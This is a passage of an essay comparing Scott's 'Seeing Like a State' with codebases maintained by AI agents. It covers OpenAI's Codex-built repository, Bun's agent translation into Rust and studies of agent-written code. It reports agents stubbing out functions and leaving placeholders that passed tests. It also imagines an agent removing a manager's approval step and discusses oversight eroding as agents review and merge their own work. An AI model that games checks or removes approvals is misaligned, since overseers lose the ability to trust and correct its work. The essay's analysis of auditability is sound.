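This supports a modest version of the analogy. Agents can meet the first of Scott's four conditions without help, and enthusiastic managers can meet the second. But most companies have employees who can object, customers who can leave and courts that can intervene, so the analogy gives little reason to expect anything like collectivisation and more reason to expect a slow loss like that in the forests. Employees' objections will weaken if the people who understand the old system leave.

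*a review of seeing like a state in six tweets* argues that Scott blamed the wrong condition. It compares his list of conditions for disaster to saying that the worst wildfires need dry brush, a long drought, strong winds and a committed arsonist. The arsonist is the authoritarian state, which is where the review says a critique of the disasters should begin. That is persuasive about the millions who died in forced collectivisation, but it doesn't explain the spruce plantations, which would have exhausted the soil under any government.

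The economist Brad DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, asked why Scott began with German foresters who failed rather than English farmers who had learned through experiments to rotate crops sustainably. Scott's cases show how simplification can go wrong, but they aren't a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

DeLong also thought that Scott had largely repeated Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning, that people on the spot know things no planner can collect. But as *Markets and Metis* explains, Hayek considered the price system indispensable, while Scott thought that capitalist markets also simplify harmfully. DeLong called Scott's claim about markets "undemonstrated". He saw metis everywhere in large firms, including in the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode past a supermarket scanner, and he argued that when a firm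 designs such skill out, competitors that value it take over the business.

If DeLong is right, a wholesaler whose agents destroy useful knowledge will lose customers to one that keeps it. But competition works slowly when the damage is delayed, as it was in the spruce plantations, which outperformed the old forests for a whole crop. Customers also pay no more for a correct invoice because an auditor could explain it, so a company can lose auditability for years without losing a sale. Levy (2010), in *Letters to the Editor*, thought that Scott's real forerunner was Adam Smith, who criticised rulers for flattening society so that their policies would meet no resistance. This danger differs from a planner's ignorance. An agent told to speed up refunds might remove the manager's approval because it is the slowest step, even if the agent understood the business correctly.

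### What legibility makes possible

Scott argued that legibility increases what the authorities can do, whatever they intend. He acknowledged that standardisation has done a great deal of good. Cholera killed 18,400 people in Paris in 1832, and Haussmann's sewers, aqueducts and wider streets later made the city much healthier for those who could stay. Reports from a network of American hospitals allowed the Centers for Disease Control to identify Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. The same power can also be used for murder. In 1941 the city statistics office in occupied Amsterdam drew a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents, which guided their deportation.

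Illegibility can also protect the wrong people. DeLong's *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010) describes how the Roman emperor Justinian complained in 542 that landlords were hiring away his soldiers for private business, but could not see what happened on their estates. One tenant, Anoup, was legally free but wrote to his landlord, Flavius Apion, as a "wretched slave". Apion had headed part of Justinian's administration, so the emperor relied for information on the people he needed to watch.

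Before the agent arrived at the wholesaler, a programmer who alone understood the invoicing software could refuse changes she disliked, and tidier code would have weakened her power over the company. But if the agent now maintains the software and also writes the reports on how the software is working, the finance director is in much the same position as Justinian.

AI could also make simplification less necessary. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) uses Scott to argue that language models could help institutions take in cultural context that standard metrics leave out. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes a related case for AI that helps courts, legislators and the public judge government decisions they would otherwise lack the time or expertise to follow. Both works describe what AI could do if institutions used it well. At the wholesaler, an agent could ask the clerks the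 reasons for every odd rule and answer an auditor's questions in plain English. The auditor would still need a way to check those answers without the agent's help.

### Predictions about agent-run environments

Farrell's *High Modernism made our world* describes Scott's work as a rich source of useful comparisons for people trying to understand Silicon Valley. Such a comparison suggests what to measure, but it cannot show that agents will repeat what foresters did.

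If agents make a codebase readable mainly to themselves, people should take longer and longer to make a given change, while agents take no longer than before. If agents make it uniform, both people and agents should get faster. Researchers could test this by borrowing Trivedi and Schmitt's method and giving programmers and agents the same tasks on copies of one codebase from before and after a year of agent maintenance.

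The reasons for rules should disappear faster than the rules themselves, because tests protect a rule such as the hospitals' ten extra days, while usually nothing protects the explanation for it. To check this, an auditor could list fifty unusual rules with their reasons before a large restructuring and count how many of each remain afterwards. Old decisions should also suddenly become harder to trace when the restructuring happens, as they did in the Philippines, rather than gradually as they age.

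If an agent's workflow has no place for what employees know, they will probably develop workarounds, such as clerks keeping private spreadsheets. Soviet farmers did something similar when they grew most of the country's fruit and vegetables on tiny private plots outside the plan. A company could look for such spreadsheets, or have its clerks follow the agent's manual exactly for one day and count the invoices that go wrong.

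The trouble should also come late. A company that hands a well-understood system to agents can draw for years on what its staff remember, as the first spruces drew on the old soil. Early results will then look good but be a poor guide to the long run. The best evidence will come from systems that agents have maintained for years after the original programmers left. If newcomers can still learn such a system as quickly as before, and can still restore an earlier version, the lesson of the forests does not carry over to software.

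## Two codebases handed to agents

Coding agents are too new for anyone to have studied a codebase that agents maintained for many years. But two teams have handed agents nearly all the work on a large codebase and described in detail how they did it. At OpenAI, agents built a new product from an empty repository, and the engineers organised the repository mainly for agents to read. At Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, agents translated more than half a million lines of code into another programming language in eleven days. Both accounts come from companies that sell the agents, but Bun's code is public, and outsiders have argued about the translation ever since.

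### OpenAI's product without hand-written code

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started a software project on the rule that nobody would write any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the repository held about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end, averaging 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product. The team estimated that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

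Progress was slow in the early weeks. Lopopolo blames the agent's surroundings rather than the model, because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed to work towards large goals. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers worked out what it was missing, such as a tool, a rule or a document, and had Codex add it to the repository. They did not write the code themselves.

Early on, the team had to rethink AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that the agent receives when it starts work. They had first put all their guidance in this one file. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the long file crowded out the task and the relevant code. Codex could not identify which rules mattered most or which were out of date, and the engineers stopped maintaining the file. They cut it to about 100 lines and made it a table of contents for a directory called docs.

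That directory holds the design decisions, the product specifications, a list of known technical debt, and quality grades for each part of the software. It also holds current and completed plans for complex changes, with a log of the decisions made during the work. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and linked to one another. A "doc-gardening" agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match what the code does and proposes corrections.

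The engineers put so much into the repository because Codex could not use anything outside it, including decisions recorded only in a chat thread or in someone's memory. Under the heading "Agent legibility is the goal", Lopopolo explains that the team optimised the repository first for Codex to read.

The code follows a rigid plan. Each business area has the same six layers, from basic data types up to the screens users see, and the layers may depend on one another in only one direction. Linters, programs that scan code for broken rules, enforce this order along with rules on names, file sizes and the format of logs. Codex also wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on fixing the problem. Lopopolo notes that companies usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers.

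Codex can also start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser, and search its logs and performance measurements. An engineer can therefore ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure the startup time, change the code and measure again. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep. When a task is finished, the system deletes that copy of the application and its logs.

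Before a change merges, Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve it. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and Codex often merges its own. Few checks can block a merge. If a test fails only some of the time, the team often lets the change through and deals with the failure in a later run. Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible in a slower project, but argues that when agents produce far more than people can inspect, corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work. That argument is reasonable for mistakes that show up quickly, but weaker for those that nobody notices until other code depends on them.

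Codex also copies whatever patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but could not keep up. They wrote down a set of principles, and agents now scan the code for violations on a schedule and propose small fixes. Most take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

### Which readers benefit

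Much of this, including the predictable layers and recorded decisions, would help people as well as agents. Lopopolo says that a chat discussion Codex cannot find is equally unknown to someone who joins the team three months later.

Other changes help agents more than people. The team sometimes had Codex write its own version of part of a public library, because the library's behaviour was hard to inspect from inside the repository. One example is a small helper that limits how many operations run at once. A new engineer may already know the public library but will have to learn the replacement. The team also accepts code that people would find unattractive, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to future runs of the agent.

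Optional review matters more than style, because reviewing is one of the main ways engineers learn what is in a codebase. Lopopolo doesn't give the share of pull requests that a person read, the number of defects, or how long an engineer would need to make a change without Codex. Output per engineer rose as the team grew, so the newcomers could evidently direct the agent, but they may not have understood the code.

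The documents have a weakness too, since Codex wrote them, along with the tests and many of the review comments. An automatic check can confirm that a document exists and has the right links, but not that its stated reason for a decision is true. The doc-gardening agent treats the code's behaviour as the standard, so if the code no longer does what people wanted, the agent could "correct" an accurate document to match the mistake.

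Lopopolo says the team does not know how coherent the architecture will be after years in a system written entirely by agents. Five months is too short to tell, and most of the engineers who gave the original instructions were presumably still there to explain them. Lopopolo also cautions against assuming that the results would apply to a repository without a similar investment in tools and structure.

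### Bun's eleven-day translation

The Bun team started with a large, human-written product that millions of developers already relied on. Jarred Sumner began it in 2021 and wrote the first version himself within a year, in the programming language Zig. Developers now download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company whose model did the translation.

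In Zig, programmers must release each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. If they forget, the program leaks memory, gradually using up what the computer has. If they release memory too early or twice, the program may crash or become open to attack. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) writes that the team could have kept fixing such bugs one at a time forever. Rust, another programming language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after it has been released.

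Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need a year to rewrite it, during which they could not improve anything else. He instead tried a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5. He asked for a nearly literal translation with the same architecture, so that the team would still recognise its own code.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into PORTING.md, an instruction file for this one job. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the file ran to about 600 lines. One rule required agents to leave a note wherever they had to rearrange code to satisfy Rust's compiler, so that anyone comparing the two versions later would not be confused. In a second document, Claude worked out how long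 each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read over both documents.

After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. Within two minutes they were undoing one another's work, because they shared one copy of the repository and ran commands that affected all of it. He had Claude forbid those commands and divided the work among four copies with 16 agents each, or about 64 at once. At the peak they wrote 1,300 lines a minute.

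One agent wrote each change and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Another agent then applied their corrections. In one case, the compiler accepted new code that released memory a library was still using and would later release again. A reviewer caught the error.

None of the first draft worked, and at one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, or wrote long comments to justify a workaround. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He generally corrected the instructions that produced bad code instead of fixing the code by hand.

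The agents then worked through Bun's existing test suite, which could test either version because it is written in a third language, TypeScript. On Linux the suite contains more than 60,000 tests that make almost 1.4 million checks. On 14 May 2026 every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the change, which added 1,009,272 lines to the repository. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

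### What the tests missed

By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and failed in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig code carried out a necessary step inside an internal check. Rust removes that kind of check from the version users receive, so the step was lost there, while the developers' test version kept the check and worked correctly.

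Another regression is more relevant to auditing. Bun stores long file names in blocks of memory, and the Zig code made room for 2,048 names in each block. An agent wrote 64 instead, with a comment saying this was a placeholder until a later phase. Nobody replaced it before the merge. The maximum number of file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. The agent had accurately recorded the unfinished work, but the placeholder still passed two reviewing agents and the whole test suite, though a simple search for unfinished work would have found it.

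By Sumner's count, the translation also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. When a program used Bun to package the same project 2,000 times in a row, for example, the Zig version ended up holding about 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the Rust version about 0.6. The change of language wasn't the only cause, because the team also improved its tools for finding leaks.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Bun's developers had rushed from one feature to the next for years without fixing bugs or reducing technical debt, well before they used AI, and that the language was never the main problem. He also asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million "unreviewed" lines when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig code. Kelley has an interest in defending Zig, as Sumner has in promoting Claude, and they disagree about whether the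 team had been fuzzing the Zig version (feeding it random input to provoke crashes).

Kelley is right that passing the tests doesn't show that the code is sound. But in May the tests had to show less than before, only that the new version behaved like the old one, while Rust's compiler checked for many of the memory errors that the tests had always missed. Most of the 19 regressions were in behaviour that no test covered and that Rust's rules permit.

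Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the old and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences, so "unreviewed" is too strong. He doesn't say how much he read, but reading every added line in eleven days would have meant reading about 92,000 lines a day, so most of the code must have merged before any person had read it.

The compiler's guarantee is also incomplete. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler cannot prove safe. Bun's Rust code uses the word about 13,000 times. According to Sumner, the marked blocks cover some 27,000 of about 780,000 lines, and 78 percent of them are a single line, often a call to a library written in another language. These operations were just as risky in the Zig code, but they were not marked. An auditor who suspects a memory error can now start by searching for the word, although the cause may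 lie in nearby code that the marked line relies on.

The team gave up some of its line-by-line familiarity with the code, and in return a compiler now checks most of that code for memory errors at every build.

### The dispute over gradual disempowerment

*Bun's Migration from Zig to Rust as a Potential Case Study*, posted on the forum LessWrong before Sumner published his account, calls the translation a good "toy model" of gradual disempowerment. According to the post, Bun's developers once wrote the code themselves and understood each line. They then delegated the writing to agents but still knew the language and its hidden assumptions. After the move to Rust, agents had written all the code, in a language the post describes as harder to read, and were themselves supervised largely by tests and other agents. Because many programs depend on Bun, and other systems depend on those programs,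 the effects would spread.

The post supports this with two figures that differ from Sumner's. It reports that the codebase grew by about two thirds, from about 600,000 lines to over a million, and treats the growth as a sign that people may no longer be able to maintain it. For comparison, it puts the widely used database SQLite at about 400,000 lines. Sumner's figures of 535,496 lines before and about 780,000 in July imply an increase of less than half. The true increase may be even smaller, because he left comments out of the Zig count and doesn't say whether he did the same for Rust. The figure of a million matches the number of lines the merge added, including comments and any other text.

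The post also gives the duration as six days, without a source, and cites the speed as evidence of minimal human supervision. Sumner counts eleven days from the start of the work to the merge. The difference hardly affects the argument, since one engineer could not have read the code in either period. But by Sumner's account the supervision was more than minimal, because he spent most of those days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions.

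A bigger difficulty is that some of the familiarity the translation supposedly destroyed had probably gone already. According to the post, Sumner said the team had stopped typing code even before Anthropic bought the company, and by then an account run by Claude Code had more merged pull requests than any other contributor. This makes the loss more gradual, which suits the post's thesis, but it also makes the switch to Rust less important than it appeared.

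Commenters disagreed about whether this was disempowerment. One thought that people had gained power because they could now change software on a scale that used to be impossible, and that their skills were moving up a level, as they had when the computer was invented. Another answered that gradual disempowerment always looks like empowerment locally. A third argued that people had lost the ability to monitor the architecture of their programs, and that competition between companies kept them from regaining it.

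The second commenter has a point, but anyone who counts every gain in power as a possible step towards losing it needs a way to identify the harmful cases. One test is whether the people in charge could still refuse or reverse a change. Sumner could in May 2026, because he had written the first version of Bun, had a working Zig version, and chose when to merge. So the case is a poor example of lost control so far, even if he had read little of the new code.

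Other commenters doubted that the case was new. One compared it to programmers who paste in code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow without really reading it. Another compared it to modern farming, where people still choose the goals but could not feed everyone without machines, and saw the danger as fragility rather than a loss of power. A third compared agent-written code to the genome, which is tangled yet works extremely well, and suggested that people need simplicity only because their own minds are limited. But nobody has to audit a genome for broken promises to customers. People who want to check agents' work still need simple code, even if the agents do not.

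### Bun since the merge

According to the LessWrong post, one sign that the project was failing would be a codebase that kept growing at a compounding rate. Sumner's July figure gives no sign of that, but Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that the number of open pull requests (proposed changes) from Bun's AI account nearly doubled, from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July. He calculated that running the automatic tests on all of them, one after another, would take 86 days. He also noted that the $165,000 left out the cost of the test machines and of the Anthropic employees who kept working on the code. Assuming the work still cost $10,000 a day, he guessed that the total was approaching $800,000.

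Sumner had announced the first stable Rust release for 7 July, but it came out six weeks late. Shortly before the release, Piirainen, a disappointed user, reported in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Bun had more than 5,000 open pull requests, compared with 441 for React, a popular tool for building web pages. In the preceding month, the AI account had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that six months earlier most of Bun's pull requests had come from people prompting Claude, but that most now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

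A backlog of 5,000 proposals shows that changes don't merge simply because an agent has written them. It also shows that agents are proposing changes much faster than the project can decide on them, which gives the team a strong reason to hand those decisions to agents too.

The software itself seems to have kept working well. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, two months before the stable release, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code in July. Prisma, a database company, had run into memory leaks and lost connections in the Zig version and fixed what it could in Bun's code. The Rust version handled the same situations without trouble, and Prisma launched a hosting service on it.

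The stable release came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 2,900 issues fixed since the previous major version. Bun also passes 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program it aims to replace. Two weeks later, the notes for version 1.4.1 listed another 202 fixed issues, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) added 166 in October. These totals include old bugs, new bugs and missing features, so we can't tell from them how much trouble the translation caused. The Node.js tests are better evidence, because people outside Bun decided the right answers.

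The October release also includes a port of an existing program that checks TypeScript code for certain errors. The port passes all of TypeScript's official conformance tests, so Bun is again relying on an earlier program and a ready-made test suite. Gergely thinks the method needs an engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite and plenty of money for the model. The first requirement may become harder to meet. Sumner could tell when the agents had gone wrong because he had built Bun himself, but an engineer who has only ever directed agents will know less about what the code is supposed to do.

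### Who could still audit each codebase

Anyone can download Bun's code without Anthropic's permission, but auditing it requires knowing Zig, Rust and something about how JavaScript works, which rules out most people. Reading all of the Rust code at 300 lines an hour would take about 2,600 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, but an auditor would rarely need to read it all. The agents translated file by file, and the average Zig file had about 370 lines, so she could compare one file as it stood in May with its translation in perhaps three hours. She could also run the same program on both versions of Bun and look for differences.

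OpenAI's repository is private, so only the company's employees and people it lets in can audit it. At the same speed, a million lines would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years. The table of contents and the fixed layers should help an auditor find the right part of the code much sooner than that, and she may learn from the decision logs why it is there. But she has nothing older or more independent to compare it with. Codex wrote the code, the tests and the documents, so she would have to ask the engineers whether a written reason is the one they had in mind. Asking them is practical while they still remember, but it becomes steadily less reliable.

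An auditor could have difficulty finding out who wanted a change in either codebase. When Codex merges a pull request, it often combines the steps of its work into a single entry, which OpenAI's auditor would have to trace back to an engineer's request. At Bun, a growing number of requests come from another session of Claude, and the auditor may have to follow several of them before reaching a person, if there is one.

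The Bun team could have gone back most easily on the day of the merge, when it had an equivalent Zig version. Users can still install that version, but it lacks every fix and feature added since May, and the team has stopped developing it. OpenAI's team can restore any earlier state of its repository, but Codex wrote all of those states. If the engineers wanted a version that people had written and understood, they would have to start from scratch, which they estimate would take ten times as long as the original project.

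Bun's advantage will shrink as agents rewrite the literal translation into more natural Rust, because less of the code will correspond to the Zig files. OpenAI's documents are supposed to stay current, so its repository could eventually become the easier of the two to audit, if the reasons recorded in them are true. Prisma's engineers once repaired Bun's Zig code from outside the team that wrote it. A good test of how much harder the translation has made Bun to audit would be whether an outside company can still do that in the Rust version without asking an agent to explain the code.

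## What studies find about code written by agents

OpenAI and Bun had expert engineers and large budgets for running models, so other teams may fare differently. Researchers have looked for three problems in agents' code across thousands of other projects. The code may be untidy, with repeated lines and overly long functions. It may be harder for agents to change, so they fail more often at the next task. Or it may be harder for people to understand, which matters most to an auditor. Many studies measure untidiness, fewer measure how well agents work with one another's code, and very few measure how well people do.

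### The same task on human and agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do worse when they build on an agent's code than on a person's. The method, CodeThread, starts from collections of real programming tasks, each with a problem description, the project's code at the time, the developers' solution, and a test suite.

In one example, the researchers deleted the body of a function that moves data between servers and kept its name and inputs. An AI model described what the function should do, and an agent wrote a replacement from the description. The replacement had to pass every test that the original passed, and it had to leave the project's next problem unsolved so that there was something left to do in the second step. The agent then tried to solve that problem on two copies of the project, one with the developers'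 function and one with the agent's.

The developers' function returned zero to signal to the rest of the program that a move had failed. The agent's version searched the error message for certain keywords and, if it found them, printed the message and continued. None of the tests in the first step detected the difference. The agent did not correct it in the second step, and the copy containing the agent's function failed the final tests.

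The pool held 1,377 suitable tasks, but the main comparison covers the 406 on which all four models had produced usable code in the first step. Each model attempted each version once. The published percentages work out to these totals:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 (53%) | 191 (47%) |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46%) | 187 (46%) |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52%) | 173 (43%) |
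| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53%) | 192 (47%) |

The largest drop was on a collection of long changes to professional codebases, where GLM 4.7's success rate fell by 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2 to 32.0 percent. On average, the models lost about 8 points on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 4 points on bug fixes. But GPT-5 did equally well on both kinds of code overall. Some results for single collections mean little because they rest on so few tasks. The smallest collection had only 16 shared tasks, so GPT-5's fall of 12.5 points there amounts to two tasks.

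To find out why agent code caused more failures, Patel and colleagues examined 454 cases in which a model succeeded on one copy and failed on the other. In 64 percent of them, the model succeeded only on the human copy. Standard measures of the complexity of the first-step code barely predicted which copy would fail. But the odds that only the human copy would work were 1.8 times as high when the agent's function checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the developers' function. Those odds also rose when the agent's second change added more lines to the agent copy than to the human one.

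These clues still don't explain most of the failures. An AI judge reviewed 262 cases in which only the human copy worked and the agent's first function differed from the original in how it behaved or was built. The judge attributed 54 of the failures to that difference and 195 to something else.

The experiment may also overstate how hard agent code is to change. The agent never saw the original function, so it may not have known to keep a rule that the description left out. In another example, the developers' function refused a call with two lists, while the agent's function accepted it. The second task involved editing a different function, but the test that expected a refusal failed because the agent's code had lost a rule that no earlier test protected, not because the code was hard to modify. Most of Bun's 19 regressions had a similar cause, even though the agents there could read the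 original. At the wholesaler, an agent might replace a function that stops when a customer's tax number is missing with one that leaves the field blank, and the invoices would keep going out.

### Code that agents extend many times

Two steps are too few to show whether such problems accumulate. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models work through 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total, extending their own code from stage to stage. At each stage, the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the tests or its earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that handles only Python at first. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by structure, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python's rules into every function at the start has to rewrite a lot of code later.

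The researchers measured untidiness in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in its tangled functions, defined as those with more than ten independent paths through them. Each "if" or loop adds to the number of paths. A function's complexity is its number of paths times the square root of its length in lines, so a 100-line function with 20 paths scores 20 × 10 = 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten 25-line functions with two paths each, they score 2 × 5 = 10 apiece, or 100 together. Erosion is then 200 out of 300, or 67 percent.

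Average erosion in the agents' programs was almost the same, at 68 percent, compared with 34 percent in 473 open-source Python projects. Average verbosity was 44 percent for the agents and 19 percent for the open-source projects. Erosion rose during 77 percent of the agents' runs and in 53 percent of the projects. In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of one helper function for all of them.

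The comparison is rough, because the agents' programs were new and small, while some of the open-source projects had up to two million lines and had been maintained for years. Orlanski and colleagues also found that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but each agent step added a whole feature, while a step in a human project could be a one-line correction. Nobody reviewed the agents' work or asked them to tidy up, the way the engineers at OpenAI did.

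When the researchers gave GPT 5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 49 to 21 percent, well below the average for the open-source projects, and its verbosity fell from 32 to 21 percent. Code written under such instructions started out better but usually still got worse from stage to stage, although GPT 5.4's code improved. With the list, GPT 5.5 also passed fewer stages in full, 9.2 percent instead of 14.8, and each stage cost more. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, which reported both improvements and harms, and likewise found that quality depended on the wording of the request, the specification of the task and the developer's expertise.

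No model solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish, and the best result for single stages was GPT 5.5's 14.8 percent. The scoring, rather than agents' difficulty with their own messy code, may explain these results. To pass a stage, a program must also pass the tests from every earlier stage, so one early mistake can make it fail all the later ones. GPT 5.5 passed 67 percent of stages when only the tests of each stage's core features counted. Trivedi and Schmitt found that Claude succeeded equally often on tidy and untidy versions of the same code, which is another reason to doubt that untidiness caused most of the failures.

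### Debt in real projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by the Cursor settings files in their repositories and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files. They then compared how the two groups changed over time, so that a trend affecting both groups, such as open-source projects becoming less active, would cancel out.

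Adopters wrote much more code, but only for the first two months. The complexity of their code rose by 42 percent relative to the other projects, and warnings from an automatic checker rose by 30 percent. Both increases lasted. The 42 percent figure is from the paper's results table; its discussion gives 25 percent. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

Most of this increase came from the codebases getting larger. After He and colleagues adjusted for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9 percent. Page for page, code from projects that adopted Cursor was therefore only slightly worse than code from other projects, if at all. Adjusting for size is right for judging the agent's skill, but an auditor with two weeks still has to deal with the whole codebase.

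It is less clear why the extra speed disappeared. Higher complexity did slow projects later, but the researchers estimate that it would have had to increase roughly threefold to cancel out the boost from Cursor. They think many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. A settings file shows only that somebody tried the tool, and half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. A company that requires code review might see less debt, or more sustained use.

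In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 commits that listed one of five AI tools as author or co-author, drawn from 6,299 open-source projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code immediately before and after each commit. About 91 percent of the commits introduced no problem that the checkers could detect. The remaining 9 percent introduced 484,366 problems, of which 89 percent were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it.

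The AI tools' commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net improvement. But they introduced more errors that could make a program fail than they fixed, and about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed.

The most common code smell was a catch-all error handler, with 41,374 cases. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote code that loads a data file and ignores any error in doing so. A handler like this can hide a failure from everyone, including an auditor, but the checker classifies it as untidiness, along with unused variables, which are harmless.

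Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace and a reliably human sample is hard to find. We therefore cannot tell from their totals whether people would have introduced fewer problems.

### How long problems last and who repairs them

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the project. The share hardly varied with age, at 21.3 percent for problems less than three months old and 22.8 percent for those older than nine months. This suggests that developers who fix a problem usually do so early, and that the problems they miss tend to stay. However, the older problems came from earlier tools and partly from other projects, so the groups may differ in more than age.

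More than 100,000 of these problems had accumulated by February 2026, mainly because the number of AI commits was growing quickly. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that about 14 percent of the reported problems were not real and that the record of whether a problem had survived was wrong in 15 percent of cases. A problem also counted as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, so the 77 percent that disappeared includes some that nobody deliberately fixed.

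The paper gives examples of repairs but no count of who made them. A maintainer of Intel's camera software took three weeks to define a value that GitHub Copilot had used without defining it. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, a similar mistake by the agent Devin lasted 42 days. A third repair removed a security risk that Copilot had introduced. The paper's text credits this repair to a human developer, but a caption describes it as Copilot-assisted.

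Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, took 508 files that agents had created by July 2025 and 508 files that people had created in the same 100 projects over the same period. They tracked every later change to these files until the end of January 2026.

In the study, files written by agents needed about half as many changes as human files in the first month, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. Over the whole period, agents' files had 1,543 changes, of which 181 were bug fixes, while human files had 1,695, of which 284 were bug fixes. The most common reason for changing an agent's file was to add a feature.

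People made 83 percent of the changes to files written by agents, and agents made the other 17 percent. Agents made 7 percent of the changes to files written by people. Agents' real share is probably higher in both cases, because the researchers identified agents by their account names. If a developer committed an agent's work under her own name, it counted as human. The researchers also left out OpenAI's Codex, because they couldn't identify its commits.

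A file that gets few repairs may be well written, but Sawada and colleagues point out that it may also be unimportant, unused, or avoided by developers who don't understand it. Someone auditing the wholesaler's reminder module would see few changes in each case, and she would have to ask the programmers which explanation was correct.

Neither study shows what happens to debt over many releases. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to find out but, despite its title, reports no results. The researchers will take problems that developers solved before 2021, restore each project to its state just before the solution, and have an agent solve the problem without seeing the developers' work. They will compare the two solutions with checkers and add up the differences from release to release.

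The plan avoids the main weakness of the commit study because every agent solution has a human counterpart from before coding agents existed. But the agent always starts from human code, so the totals will show what its solutions would add to a human-run project, not how agents handle their own earlier work. Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that adding up separate differences only approximates real development. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen the developers' solutions in training, which would make the agents' code look more like human code than it would on new problems.

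### From metrics to human understanding

Most of these results depend on metrics that software calculates from the code's text. Some are meant to reflect how hard the code is for people to follow. The complexity score in the Cursor study, for example, rises with nested conditions and interruptions in the flow of a program, but it doesn't measure whether the names make sense or whether anyone knows why a rule exists. Metrics for duplication and size would have recorded only an improvement in the wholesaler's reminder module, even though the comment about the hospitals was gone.

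He et al. concede that complexity scores, which were designed for human code, may misjudge code written by AI. Tools that check one file at a time will miss most problems in a project's overall design, and Liu et al. excluded design, documentation and tests from their definition of technical debt. Patel et al. found that complexity scores cannot predict where an agent will fail, and the scores may be no better at predicting where a person will struggle to understand the code.

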